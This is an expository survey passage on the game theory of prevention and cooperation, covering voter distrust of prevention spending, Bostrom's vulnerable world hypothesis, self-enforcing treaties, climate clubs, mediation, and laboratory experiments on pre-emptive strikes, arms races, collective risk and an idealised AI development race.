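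In a simplified example, 30% of politicians are in league with contractors and would like to spend 10 on a useless flood barrier. The other 70% want a barrier only when it would be worth 40, which happens in 30% of terms. Voters can't tell a good barrier from a useless one before the next election. If all politicians did as they liked, an incumbent who built a barrier would be 59% likely to be corrupt, compared with 30% for an untried challenger. Rational voters would therefore replace the builder. Politicians who care enough about re-election foresee this and build nothing, whether they are honest or corrupt. Voters then learn nothing about the incumbent and have no reason to prefer a challenger.

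Suspicion makes these voters worse off. If they tolerated all barrier-building, the average barrier would be worth about 16 and cost 10. But by election day the money has been spent, and voters can only decide whom to trust with the next term. A public assessment by engineers whom voters trusted would remove the problem, because an honest politician could then build a good barrier without looking corrupt.

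A disaster can also provide the missing evidence. *Learning about voter rationality* (2023) argues that a natural disaster changes what voters can learn about an incumbent. Election results may therefore shift after a flood even if nobody blames the government for the weather. A flood would show whether the barrier worked, but leaders can't count on one happening before the next election.

Governments may underspend on prevention even when voters support it. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2025) reports strong support for prevention and for candidates who pursue it. This is compatible with Gailmard and Patty's argument, since people may want a flood barrier and still distrust the politician who orders it.

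### What prevention costs a state with a rival

A state with a rival can also lose ground by investing in prevention. Suppose each of two rival states can adopt a safeguard, such as slower testing of a new weapon. A state that adopts it immediately loses 5 units of strategic position, and its rival gains 5. In 20 years, the safeguard would reduce the risk of a disaster by two percentage points, and the disaster would cause each state a loss of 500 units. With an annual discount factor of 0.95, that reduction is worth 3.6 units to each state today.

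A state that adopts the safeguard alone loses 1.4, and its rival gains 8.6. If both adopt it, their losses of position cancel out and each gains 7.2. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, so neither state adopts the safeguard.

The result depends on the harm being late, shared and uncertain. Changing any one of these conditions could make the safeguard worth more to a state acting alone than the 5 it loses in position. The safeguard would be worth 10 if the disaster were due now instead of in 20 years, 7.2 if that state bore the whole loss of 1,000, or 5.4 if the safeguard cut the risk by three points instead of two. Elected leaders also have a reason to hesitate, because voters can see a lost lead more easily than a disaster that did not happen.

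### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew on incentives like these in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which proposed that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he called the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. He was unsure whether the hypothesis was true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it was false.

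In the semi-anarchic default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing illegal acts, and there is no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states. People and governments also have varied motives. Most care a good deal about their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. The condition is broader than anarchy between states because it includes governments' limited control over their own people.

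Two of the ways Bostrom described in which such a world could be vulnerable match the models above. A few powerful actors may have reason to do something devastating, as in an arms race where whoever strikes first is safe from retaliation. Or many actors may each do a little harm, as people do when they emit greenhouse gases. In the second case, Bostrom thought that half the world's population might take part for a gain of less than 1% of their income. If people became altruistic enough to require 2%, this would prevent disaster only when the gain was between 1% and 2%.

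Bostrom also imagined a different history of the atomic bomb. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not. Bostrom asked what would have happened if the calculations had left a 1% chance of destroying all life, and settling the question would have taken ten more years of study. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted everyone to wait but feared that Hitler would not. They might have concluded that the test was worth the risk. Bostrom noted that a race to build superintelligent machines could put a leading developer in a similar position.

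Bostrom argued that one actor's caution would do little in situations like these. A general solution would require far more effective policing within states, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. He thought these capacities might have to exist before the danger appeared, because international agreements can take decades and a new technology might leave only days to respond. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real threat, yet they had about 70,000 warheads between them in 1986. Decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

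Models of repeated games show that states can sometimes restrain themselves with no authority above them. But an arrangement with a 95% chance of lasting each decade has about a 40% chance of failing within a century. That risk is too high if one failure would be catastrophic, but it might be acceptable if the world could recover and try again. The case for a global authority therefore depends partly on how many failures civilisation could survive.

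Bostrom acknowledged that such an authority would create dangers of its own. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion. If people with a harmful ideology captured a world government, they might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even if a well-meaning government kept a surveillance system only for emergencies, a worse government could later take control of it. Bostrom did not try to settle whether the benefits would outweigh these risks. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively opposes worldwide surveillance because it would make totalitarian rule more likely, perhaps permanently.

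Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, added that repression can radicalise people, so more intrusive policing might create more of the people it is supposed to stop. His main example is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so the paper does not show how large this possible effect is. He proposed mapping future technologies so that governments could find the dangerous ones before anyone built them.

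Suppose a world authority would cut the risk of devastation over a century from 20% to 5%, but had a 15% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. It would be worth creating only if the tyranny were less bad than the devastation. That is far from obvious, because Bostrom's definition of devastation includes disasters from which civilisation would recover. How the authority arose would also matter. Bostrom noted that one dominant superpower could in theory provide the necessary control, but if states expected an authority to arise this way, they would have another reason to race for dominance.

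### When prevention pays for one state

Some prevention needs neither an authority nor an agreement. If one of the 20 states were six times as large as the others and stood to lose 600, the original measure would be worth 12 to it. That state would pay the full cost of 10 itself, and the other 19 would benefit without paying. But it would not pay 15 for a measure with the same effect, even though the measure would be worth 50 to the group.

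A small group can sometimes do the same. Six of the ordinary states could split the cost of the original measure, each paying about 1.7 for a benefit of 2. Each would still prefer to be one of the 14 that paid nothing, and this incentive to let others pay is a central problem in designing treaties.

Prevention can also be worthwhile when whoever funds it gets most of the benefit. An airline whose screening costs less than 180 will screen whether or not the other airline does. A state that guards its nuclear weapons against accidents mainly protects its own people, so it has good reason to do so even if other states are careless.

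When the result depends on the weakest effort, a large state's own effort is not enough. It may also have to pay for other states' contributions, as the 19 states could have done for the one that refused. Rivalry can also remove a large state's reason to act. The state that gains 12 from a measure costing 10 will not buy it if doing so also means a loss of position against its main rival worth more than 2.

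## Institutions proposed to stop races and pay for prevention

Mechanism design studies which rules lead self-interested players with private information to a chosen outcome. It usually assumes that the rules can be enforced, as when a court can make an auction's winner pay or stop a taxpayer from opting out of a tax. Without a world government, agreements between states have to work without that enforcement. Every state must expect to do better by joining an agreement than by staying out. Once it has joined, it must still prefer keeping the agreement to breaking it, even after learning things it did not know when it signed. And if the rules depend on facts that only one state knows, such as its own strength, that state must have a reason to report them truthfully.

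### What a government can do with firms

A government can make firms adopt a safeguard without their consent, by refusing a licence to any firm that skips it or by taxing the firm until skipping it is no longer profitable. In the example of two airlines that would not pay 220 to screen bags, a fine of just over 40 on any airline that did not screen would lead both to screen, whatever each expected the other to do. The government must know which safeguard it wants and be able to check whether firms have adopted it.

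Liability requires less knowledge in advance. If a firm must pay for whatever harm it causes, it has a reason to find the best precautions itself. But a firm cannot pay more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the legal economist Steven Shavell, analysed this limit. Suppose a precaution costs $5 million and cuts the chance of an accident that would do $1 billion of harm from 2% to 1%. The precaution saves society $10 million on average, so it is worth buying. But a firm with $200 million in assets can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves the firm only $2 million on average, and it will not buy it. A firm would need more than $500 million at stake for the precaution to be worth its price.

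Compulsory insurance can help, because an insurer that would have to pay the full damages has reason to charge careless firms more. But the insurer must be able to tell how careful each firm is, and no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe. For harms that large, a government has to act before the accident, by inspecting firms and withholding licences. It may hesitate if foreign rivals face no such rules, in which case governments need an agreement with each other.

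### Reciprocity and hard bargaining

In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that international institutions can be useful even without the power to compel states, because they make agreements easier to negotiate and provide information about who is keeping them. Robert Axelrod and Keohane argued in *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) that institutions can support reciprocity between states by setting standards and making conduct easier to observe. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, an inspectorate that exposed cheating after one period instead of ten would lower the discount factor needed for restraint from about 0.90 to one third, though the states would still have to punish cheating themselves.

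*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) objects that this theory covers only part of the problem. There are usually many ways to write a treaty, and governments have to settle on one before they can enforce it. A long future makes enforcement easier because a government that cheats has more to lose, but it also makes the terms matter for longer, so each side has more reason to hold out for better ones.

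In his model, two states must choose between two versions of a deal, and each prefers a different one. Suppose each loses 5 a year until they reach a deal. After that, the state that gets its preferred version receives 1 a year and the other receives nothing. If they discount the future at 10% a year, getting the preferred version is worth 10. A state is therefore willing to keep losing 5 a year by holding out if its rival gives in at a rate of 0.5 a year, since 0.5 × 10 = 5. In the equilibrium with the longest delays, both give in at that rate, and they reach a deal after one year on average. At a discount rate of 2%, the preferred version is worth 50, so each gives in at a rate of only 0.1 a year and the average delay is five years.

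The table compares this delay with the ease of enforcement, assuming that undetected cheating is worth 2 a year and that discovery permanently ends the deal.

| Discount rate | Longest detection lag at which the deal still holds | Average delay before a deal |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 2.5 years | 10 weeks |
| **10%** | 12.5 years | 1 year |
| **2%** | 63 years | 5 years |

Fearon thought this explained the early Cold War better than a repeated prisoner's dilemma does. In June 1955, the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote in a memo that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States a bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had concluded that most American officials preferred the race to any agreement they could expect to get, the situation Oye calls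 deadlock. Fearon replied that Dulles was holding out for better terms. The memo supports Fearon's reading, since Dulles would have had no use for bargaining power unless he expected to bargain.

Fearon acknowledged, however, that this result is not general. If states can propose any compromise between the two versions and each knows how much the other loses by waiting, standard models predict immediate agreement. Long delays can return when each is unsure of the other's losses. He also warned that studies of negotiations can understate the importance of cheating, because governments that expect cheating rarely negotiate seriously.

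A deadline can shorten a standoff if both sides believe in it. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. Having the treaty last for less time would also reduce the reason to hold out, but it would weaken the threat of future retaliation.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

Retaliation works less well in a large group, because a state that stops contributing in order to punish one cheat also harms everyone else. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) asked how much a treaty can achieve if no outsider enforces it and each party stays only if it prefers to.

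Suppose each of 20 states can give up 3.5 units to provide every state, itself included, with a benefit of 1 unit. No state will do this alone, because it would give up 3.5 to gain 1. If all 20 do it under a treaty, each has a net gain of 20 − 3.5, or 16.5. But a state that left the treaty while the others continued would gain 19, so it would leave. The remaining states would then have the same reason to leave.

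The departures stop at four signatories, each of which gains 4 − 3.5, or 0.5. If one left, the other three would each get 3 − 3.5, or −0.5, by continuing, so they would stop too. The state that left would then get nothing instead of 0.5, so it stays. The 16 outsiders gain 4 each without contributing, and none of them joins because a fifth signatory would gain only 1.5.

This treaty achieves 66 of the 330 units that full cooperation would bring, or 20%. If an effort cost 10.5, 11 states would sign and the treaty would achieve 55% of the possible gain, but that gain would be only 190. With 100 states and the original cost, four would still sign, and they would achieve 4% of the possible gain. A self-enforcing treaty therefore achieves least where full cooperation would bring the most. Barrett reaches a similar conclusion about problems that many countries share.

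Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, found that stable groups are just as small when the cost of cutting emissions rises with the size of the cut. With ten identical countries, the stable outcome is five pairs. Each pair considers the harm to both its members, so carbon prices rise from a tenth of the efficient level to a fifth. Members of a larger group would have to cut more, so each would have more reason to leave. This result depends on how costs rise, and for some cost curves a stable group can be any size.

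Barrett also studied treaties in which states meet repeatedly and can punish cheats or agree to forgive them. If all 20 states have signed and one cheats, the other 19 could punish it by stopping their own efforts for a period. But they would then lose nearly everything the treaty gives them, so the cheat knows they would rather forgive it.

One way around this is to have only a few states punish the cheat. Suppose three states stop their effort for one period while the cheat resumes its own. Each of the three saves 3.5 and loses 3, so it is willing to punish. The cheat also loses 3, which is more than the 2.5 it gained by cheating, so a patient enough state would not cheat. But the 16 innocent states also lose 3 each, and they would press the three not to punish.

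### Signing only if the others sign

Many treaties come into force only after a minimum number of states have ratified them. If the treaty above required all 20, no state could benefit from the others' cuts while staying out. If the rest signed, a state would gain 16.5 by signing and nothing by refusing. *The Making of International Environmental Agreements* (2005) models countries deciding whether to ratify a minimum level of pollution control, and shows that with suitable thresholds even a treaty covering every country can come into force.

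The threshold works only if states believe the others would abandon the treaty if too few signed. If 19 states have signed and one refuses, the 19 could still gain 15.5 each by going ahead without it. A state that expects them to do so will refuse, because it would gain 19 by staying out. A threshold of four would be believable, since three states would not want to go ahead alone, but it would achieve no more than the treaty without a threshold. Requiring everyone to sign also gives each state a veto. A state that benefited only a tenth as much as the others would gain 2 from full cooperation and pay 3.5, so it would block the treaty.

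A threshold also does not stop a state from cheating once the treaty is in force. Barrett (2008) stressed in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance.

Assurance contracts apply the same principle to money. Each person pledges a sum, and the organiser collects it only if pledges reach a target, as crowdfunding websites often do. Contributors then need not fear paying for a project that too few others fund. But if everyone expects pledges to fall short, nobody has much reason to pledge. In *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998), the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed that the organiser also pay pledgers a bonus if the target is missed.

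In the example with 20 states, a sponsor could promise to pay each signatory 0.1 if any state refused to sign. A state that signed would then get 0.1 if the treaty failed and 16.5 if it succeeded, while a state that refused would get nothing. Each state therefore does better to sign, whatever it expects the others to do, so all sign and the sponsor pays nothing. If the treaty needed only 15 signatures, exactly 15 states would sign and the other five would free-ride.

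The bonus solves a coordination failure, but it relies on states believing the sponsor's promise and on some way of collecting the pledges. States could pay in advance into a fund for vaccines or asteroid defence, but they cannot deposit a promise not to arm.

Another approach makes the size of each contribution depend on the size of the others. *Global Carbon Pricing* (Cramton, MacKay and colleagues, 2017) describes a larger version of the earlier game with a shared pot that doubles. Ten selfish players have $10 each, and each dollar put in returns only 20 cents to the giver, so players who decide separately pledge nothing.

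Now a referee changes one rule so that everyone pays the lowest amount pledged. A pledge then means "I will pay this much if everyone else does." When the lowest pledge rises by $1, each player pays $1 more and gets back $2. A player cannot lose by pledging the full $10, because everyone else pays the same amount and each player gets back twice what they pay. If all the players reason this way, they all pledge $10 and end with $20. Everyone pledging nothing remains an equilibrium, but no player has a reason to prefer a low pledge to a high one.

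This rule changes the payoffs, so it can solve a prisoner's dilemma as well as a lack of trust. But it needs a referee who can make players pay, and it assumes that nobody can leave the game. Suppose one player gets back only 5 cents from each dollar in the pot. If all ten paid $1, that player would receive 50 cents, so it pledges nothing and nobody contributes. The other nine could exclude it and still get back $1.80 for every dollar each of them pays. But then Barrett's problem returns, because each of the nine would rather be excluded too, since an outsider with ordinary benefits would collect nearly as much without paying.

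Countries making a common commitment also need a way to compare their contributions. *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation*, by Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft, proposes a uniform carbon price, so that governments negotiate one number and each can choose how to reach it. Rivals negotiating arms limits rarely have such a number, because a submarine and a tank division are hard to compare.

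### Clubs that penalise outsiders

Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would set a carbon price at or above an agreed minimum and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would cover all goods because a duty based only on the carbon content of imports would put little pressure on countries to join. Coal-fired power, for example, is a large source of American emissions, but the United States exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates.

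He calculated whether the United States would gain by joining at a carbon price of $25 a ton, assuming that the other high-income countries had joined. Without a tariff, joining would cost it $8.2 billion a year, because it would spend $11.6 billion more on cutting emissions and avoid only $3.4 billion more in climate damage. With a 4% tariff, staying out would cost it $15.6 billion a year in trade losses, while joining would bring in $36.7 billion from tariffs on the remaining outsiders. After subtracting the $8.2 billion cost of joining, the United States would be $44.1 billion a year better off inside than outside.

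Most of the incentive to join comes from taxing outsiders, so it shrinks as the club grows. If every other region had joined and the tariff were 2%, staying out would cost the United States about $10 billion, not much more than the $8.2 billion cost of joining.

Nordhaus simulated 15 regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined the climate club without a tariff. At $25 a ton, tariffs of 3% or more captured all the potential gains from cooperation, and at $50, tariffs of 5% or more captured nearly all of them. At $100, cutting emissions was so expensive that some regions preferred to pay even a 10% tariff. With medium tariffs, so few regions joined at the $100 target that the average carbon price was lower than with the $50 target. Regions with carbon-intensive economies had the most to lose by joining. South Africa joined in 45% of the cases with a tariff, and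 Canada in 88%.

Members have a reason to carry out this punishment. According to Nordhaus, a country gains from a small tariff on its trading partners as long as they don't retaliate, whereas most sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them. His model assumes no retaliation, and he proposed changing trade law to authorise the tariffs and forbid outsiders to respond in kind. That change would itself require an agreement, which countries that expected to remain outsiders would have good reason to oppose. Barrett doubted that strong trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate, and preferred to break the climate problem into separate but linked agreements.

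A club can change a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which members do better by cooperating, provided that they can see who is complying and trade enough with those who are not for the loss of that trade to matter. These conditions are easier to meet for carbon prices than for arms. The trade loss of $15.6 billion was about 0.1% of American output in 2011, and a state that fears conquest or hopes for dominance is unlikely to change its policy to avoid a loss that small. A club of customers might have more influence over firms that sell dangerous technology abroad, if its market were large enough.

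### Mediators who keep secrets

Tariffs and thresholds do not help when a dispute depends on hidden strength, which a state cannot prove by announcing it. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) examines how much a mediator could help in such disputes without the power to enforce a settlement.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and war would destroy 20 of it. Each state has a 60% chance of being strong and is otherwise weak, and only it knows which. If two strong or two weak states fight, each can expect 40. If a strong state fights a weak one, the strong state can expect 70 and the weak one 10. Without talks, the best they can do is for a strong state to demand 70 and a weak state to accept 30 when it faces a strong one. War then breaks out whenever both are strong, which happens in 36% of cases.

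In direct talks, the states could first tell each other whether they are strong. Two strong states could then sometimes agree to split the prize equally. If they always did so, every weak state would claim to be strong, hoping to get 70 from a weak rival. Only the danger of fighting a strong rival keeps weak states honest. In this example, two strong states can settle at most one time in six, so the risk of war falls only to 30%.

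A mediator who speaks to each side privately can do better. If both are weak, the mediator proposes an equal split. If one is strong, the mediator proposes 70–30 in its favour two-thirds of the time and an equal split the rest of the time. If both say they are strong, the mediator proposes an equal split four-ninths of the time and otherwise walks away, which leads to war.

A strong state that receives the equal offer does not know whether its rival is weak or strong. If the rival is weak, a one-third chance, fighting would bring 70. If it is strong, a two-thirds chance, fighting would bring 40. Fighting would bring 50 on average, the same as the offer, so the state has no reason to refuse. This secrecy helps weak states, which sometimes get 50 from a strong rival instead of 30. They are less tempted to lie, so the mediator can keep them honest with fewer breakdowns, and the risk of war falls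 to 20%.

Hörner and colleagues proved that, throughout their model, a mediator is as effective as an arbitrator who can impose a settlement. For example, the arbitrator could force a strong state to accept about 63 from a weak one, but the strong state gets the same amount on average from the mediator's mixture of offers.

The mediator must keep secrets and be willing to abandon talks that might still succeed. If states know that the mediator will never walk away, weak ones can safely pretend to be strong. Hörner and colleagues conceded that a mediator who cannot commit to leaving may achieve no more than direct talks. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay found that mediation has no advantage over direct talks when each side's secret is its own cost of war, because learning that cost would not change what the other side could expect from fighting.

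### How the form of talks affects arming

So far, the 60% chance that a state is strong has been fixed. But states choose whether to arm, and they may choose differently if they expect help settling their disputes. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) adds a first stage in which each state secretly decides whether to pay to become strong.

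With the same numbers, suppose arming costs 14. If 60% of states arm and there are no talks, a strong state can expect 52 from a dispute and a weak one 38. The difference equals the cost of arming, so states have no reason to arm more or less often.

If direct talks settle one in 20 of the disputes between two strong states, being strong becomes slightly safer, so more states arm. They keep arming until an armed state again has a 60% chance of ending up at war, which is the level of danger that discourages further arming. About 63% of states are then armed, and the overall risk of war has risen from 36% to 38%, because the additional disputes between strong states outnumber those the talks settle.

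Mediation has the opposite effect. If 60% of states are armed, the mediator's proposals raise a weak state's expected payoff from 38 to 42 and leave a strong state's at 52. Being strong is then worth only 10 more than being weak, which is less than the 14 it costs to arm, so fewer states arm. The share of armed states falls to about 53%, and the risk of war falls to about 25%. This happens even if the mediator is not trying to discourage arming. Meirowitz and colleagues proved that, in their model, no institution could do better unless it had money to hand out or its own information about the two sides.

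These results do not mean that direct talks generally cause arms races. Talking can prevent a race in Baliga and Sjostrom's model, where states talk before deciding whether to arm, whereas here they talk after arming in secret. The result also holds only for a middle range of arming costs, about 13.3 to 15 in this example. If states could see each other's arms, they might arm to deter an attack, a motive the model here leaves out.

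A mediator also has little to offer when nobody is hiding anything. In a commitment problem, the declining state needs a guarantee that its rival will still honour a deal after growing stronger, and a mediator who can only make proposals cannot give one.

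## Laboratory experiments

The case for thresholds, common commitments and mediators rests on models in which players work out what is in their interest and act on it. Experimenters can test whether people behave this way by paying them to play the games.

### Attacking when there is nothing to gain

In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) let pairs of players build up earnings over many rounds. In any round, either player could "deactivate" the other. The victim lost all past earnings, earned far less from then on and could never strike back. The attacker gained no money, so players who cared only about money, and expected the same of each other, would never have attacked. Yet as many as 80% did. The researchers compared four versions of the game and concluded that players strongly feared that others might be nasty, rather than simply being nasty themselves. Mutual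 trust made attacks considerably less common.

In an experiment published in 2013 by the psychologists Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, two strangers each received 1,500 yen and had a minute to decide whether to press a button. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, cost the other player 1,000 yen and disabled the other's button. If neither pressed, both kept all their money. About half the players pressed. When only one player had a working button, and so had no attack to fear, one in 26 pressed it. This is strong evidence against spite as the main motive, because a spiteful player would have attacked a harmless partner too.

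The same team repeated the game with 176 Japanese students in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017). Each student now had 1,000 yen and stood to lose only 500, and 19% attacked. Of the 34 attackers, only five said they would be happier with a successful attack than with mutual restraint. The team had sorted the students into groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Students attacked members of their own group as often as members of the other group, so merely belonging to different groups was not enough to cause more attacks.

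Holding back earns a player more than pressing only if the partner is likely to hold back too, although Simunovic, in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, described it as clearly the choice that earns most. Suppose the partner presses with probability *p*, and two players who both press are equally likely to be first. With the original stakes, holding back is worth 1,500 − 1,000*p* yen on average and pressing is worth 1,400 − 450*p*, so pressing is better once *p* is above about 18%. Half the players pressed in the first experiment of 2013 and 30% in the second, so those who pressed earned more on average than those who held back. Players were right to fear their partners, but only because so many others were also afraid. With the smaller stakes of 2017, the threshold rises to 33%. Only 19% pressed, so holding back was the better choice.

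The game is therefore a stag hunt, and the two sets of stakes put players on opposite sides of the dividing line. The larger possible loss may explain why more people attacked in 2013, but the team did not vary the loss within a single experiment.

*The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior* reports more spite in a repeat of the game. When both players could attack, 57% did, but 32% also attacked a partner who could not attack them, which fear cannot explain. The experimenters then added a button that protected the player who pressed it. When both players could attack, 46% chose protection and only 13% attacked.

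*War or Peace?* reports a similar result with American, Chinese and Japanese players. In each country, most of those who had attacked switched to the protective button once they had one, whatever the other player's nationality. Chinese and Japanese players were more likely to keep attacking when they faced each other, but only 15% of all the Chinese players and 24% of all the Japanese players did so. These results support Jervis's argument that states would threaten each other less if they had weapons that could only defend.

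### Arms that make attack possible

In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) added weapons to the first-strike game. They paired 228 students in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between A$1.70 and A$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for A$1. A player could also pay A$1.50 to strike. If the attacker had more rockets, the other player lost all past lottery earnings and 90% of future ones. If the two had equal numbers, both suffered this loss, and if the attacker had fewer, only the attacker did. The instructions called the rockets tokens and never mentioned war.

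A strike in the last round costs money and brings nothing, so selfish players won't strike then. They therefore need no rockets in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round, so the predicted outcome is no rockets and no strikes in any round.

Abbink and colleagues ran four versions of the experiment. In the basic one, each player could see how many rockets the other had. In the second, they could not. In the third, rockets were visible and one player started with half a rocket, so their rocket counts could never be equal. The fourth kept this head start but let the players bargain each round over how to divide A$7. If they failed to agree, each kept only their lottery earnings. A strike ended the bargaining for good.

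| | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spent on rockets per player | Average in pairs without a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible rockets** | 13 of 29 (45%) | A$7.22 | A$10.38 |
| **Hidden rockets** | 3 of 29 (10%) | A$7.60 | A$7.96 |
| **Head start for one player** | 21 of 30 (70%) | A$2.43 | A$3.17 |
| **Head start and trade** | 7 of 26 (27%) | A$3.27 | A$3.63 |

The prediction failed in every version. When players could see each other's rockets, both players in 12 of the 29 pairs bought a rocket every round and stayed level to the end, spending as much as they could. This is the kind of race to expect from Fearon's model when a very small lead is enough for victory. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike, nine of them as soon as the lead appeared.

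Besides fear, players may have struck to save money or out of spite. A player who expected to go on buying rockets for protection could strike once for A$1.50 and save A$1 in every later round. Powell had argued that the expense of deterrence can cause a war in this way. Three players with visible rockets waited until the last round to strike, when they were ahead, had nothing to fear and had no more rockets to buy, so their most likely motive was spite. In Baliga and Sjostrom's model, a few players committed to arming are enough to make everyone arm, so even three such players among 58 could make the others' caution reasonable.

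Hiding the rockets made strikes much rarer. In 16 of the pairs with hidden rockets, one player was ahead at some point, but neither player knew it, and none of these pairs had a strike. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, seeing a rival's moves makes restraint easier. In this experiment, players armed about as much whether the rockets were hidden or visible, but visible rockets showed them when an attack would succeed. The result fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that a state may refuse inspectors because they could reveal its weakness.

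Giving one player a head start led to more strikes than in the basic version, although the difference was only just statistically significant. Most of these strikes came when the players were half a rocket apart. In seven of the nine pairs that stayed at peace, the gap was at least one and a half rockets, too wide for the weaker player to overtake the stronger in a single round. A clear hierarchy could therefore keep the peace cheaply.

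Trade reduced the share of pairs in which a player struck from 70% to 27%, but it didn't reduce spending on arms. Players nearly always agreed on terms, usually an equal split. Strikes may have fallen because an attacker now gave up future income, but regular dealing may also have built trust, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Abbink and colleagues added trade only to the unequal version, so the experiment doesn't show how much trade would help two equal rivals.

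### Reaching a target together

Prevention usually requires players to pay, whereas safety in the strike games required only that both do nothing. In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), Milinski and colleagues gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, the chance of losing it all was 90% for ten groups, 50% for another ten and 10% for the last ten.

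If everyone contributed a fair share of the target, €20, each player would keep €20 for certain. If nobody contributed, each would keep an average of €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Paying for prevention was therefore clearly worthwhile for the group only at the highest risk.

Five of the ten groups reached the target at a 90% risk, one did at 50% and none did at 10%. Success was more common when the risk was higher, as the models predict. But half the groups failed at the 90% risk, even though success would have left each member with five times as much as doing nothing. These groups fell only a little short, so they contributed nearly the full amount and still faced the danger. At the 10% risk, groups contributed more than half the target on average, although selfish players would have given nothing.

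In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players, unlike those in the previous experiment, don't know exactly how much they must contribute to avoid a disaster. Each player in a group of ten could contribute up to 20 chips to avoid a disaster that would cost every player €15. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed also returned €0.05 to each member of the group. Before contributing, players could propose a target and announce how much they intended to give.

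In one version, the group needed exactly 150 chips. If everyone planned to give 15, a player who held back one expensive chip would save €1 but cause a loss of €15. Everyone giving 15 was therefore an equilibrium, but so was everyone giving nothing. In another version, the number needed was equally likely to be anything from 100 to 200, so each extra chip within that range reduced the risk of the loss by only one percentage point. Including the €0.05 return, an extra chip was worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to the player who gave it, and an expensive chip cost that player €1. Uncertainty about the threshold had therefore turned a coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma.

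The groups behaved much as this calculation suggests. They usually avoided disaster when they knew the threshold, but cooperation collapsed when it was uncertain. Uncertainty about how much damage the disaster would do did not cause such a collapse when the threshold was known. Players who did not know the threshold could still agree on an ambitious target, but they did not contribute enough to meet it.

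Uncertainty about the threshold matters for any remedy that depends on knowing where danger begins. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can stay at the safety threshold because they know where it is. If each firm thought the threshold might be a little further on, it would see a small advance as adding only a little risk. Barrett and Dannenberg's players gave in to that kind of incentive. Research on what would trigger a disaster may therefore help cooperation more than further research on how bad the disaster would be.

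Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) tested a different remedy in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*. Players negotiated contributions to a public good. Participation was voluntary, and some players had higher costs or benefits than others. In one format, each player offered an individual commitment. In another, the group negotiated a package with a different commitment for each player. In the third, the group negotiated a single commitment that would apply to all.

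The uniform commitment produced more cooperation than either alternative, both when the experimenters enforced agreements and when players had to enforce them themselves. This supports Cramton and colleagues' argument for a common carbon price. It also answers part of an objection to that argument, because players with little to gain did not always wreck the negotiations. Enforcement helped the uniform commitment most.

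### A race between safe and unsafe development

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked people recruited online to play competing technology companies. In each round, each of the two players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They earned 1 point each if both chose safe development and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

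The winner then risked losing everything earned in the race to a setback. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk, *r*, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe. Losers faced no such risk.

Suppose each player is either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe players expect 59 points each, from half the prize and nine rounds at 1 point. A player who is unsafe against a safe rival wins the race and expects 121.6(1 − *r*), so mutual safety is stable only if *r* is at least about 0.52. Two unsafe players expect 68(1 − *r*) each, while one who switched to safety would lose the race and get 5.4, so mutual unsafe play is stable until *r* reaches about 0.92. Between these two values, both outcomes are stable and the game is a stag hunt. Above 0.92, only mutual safety is stable.

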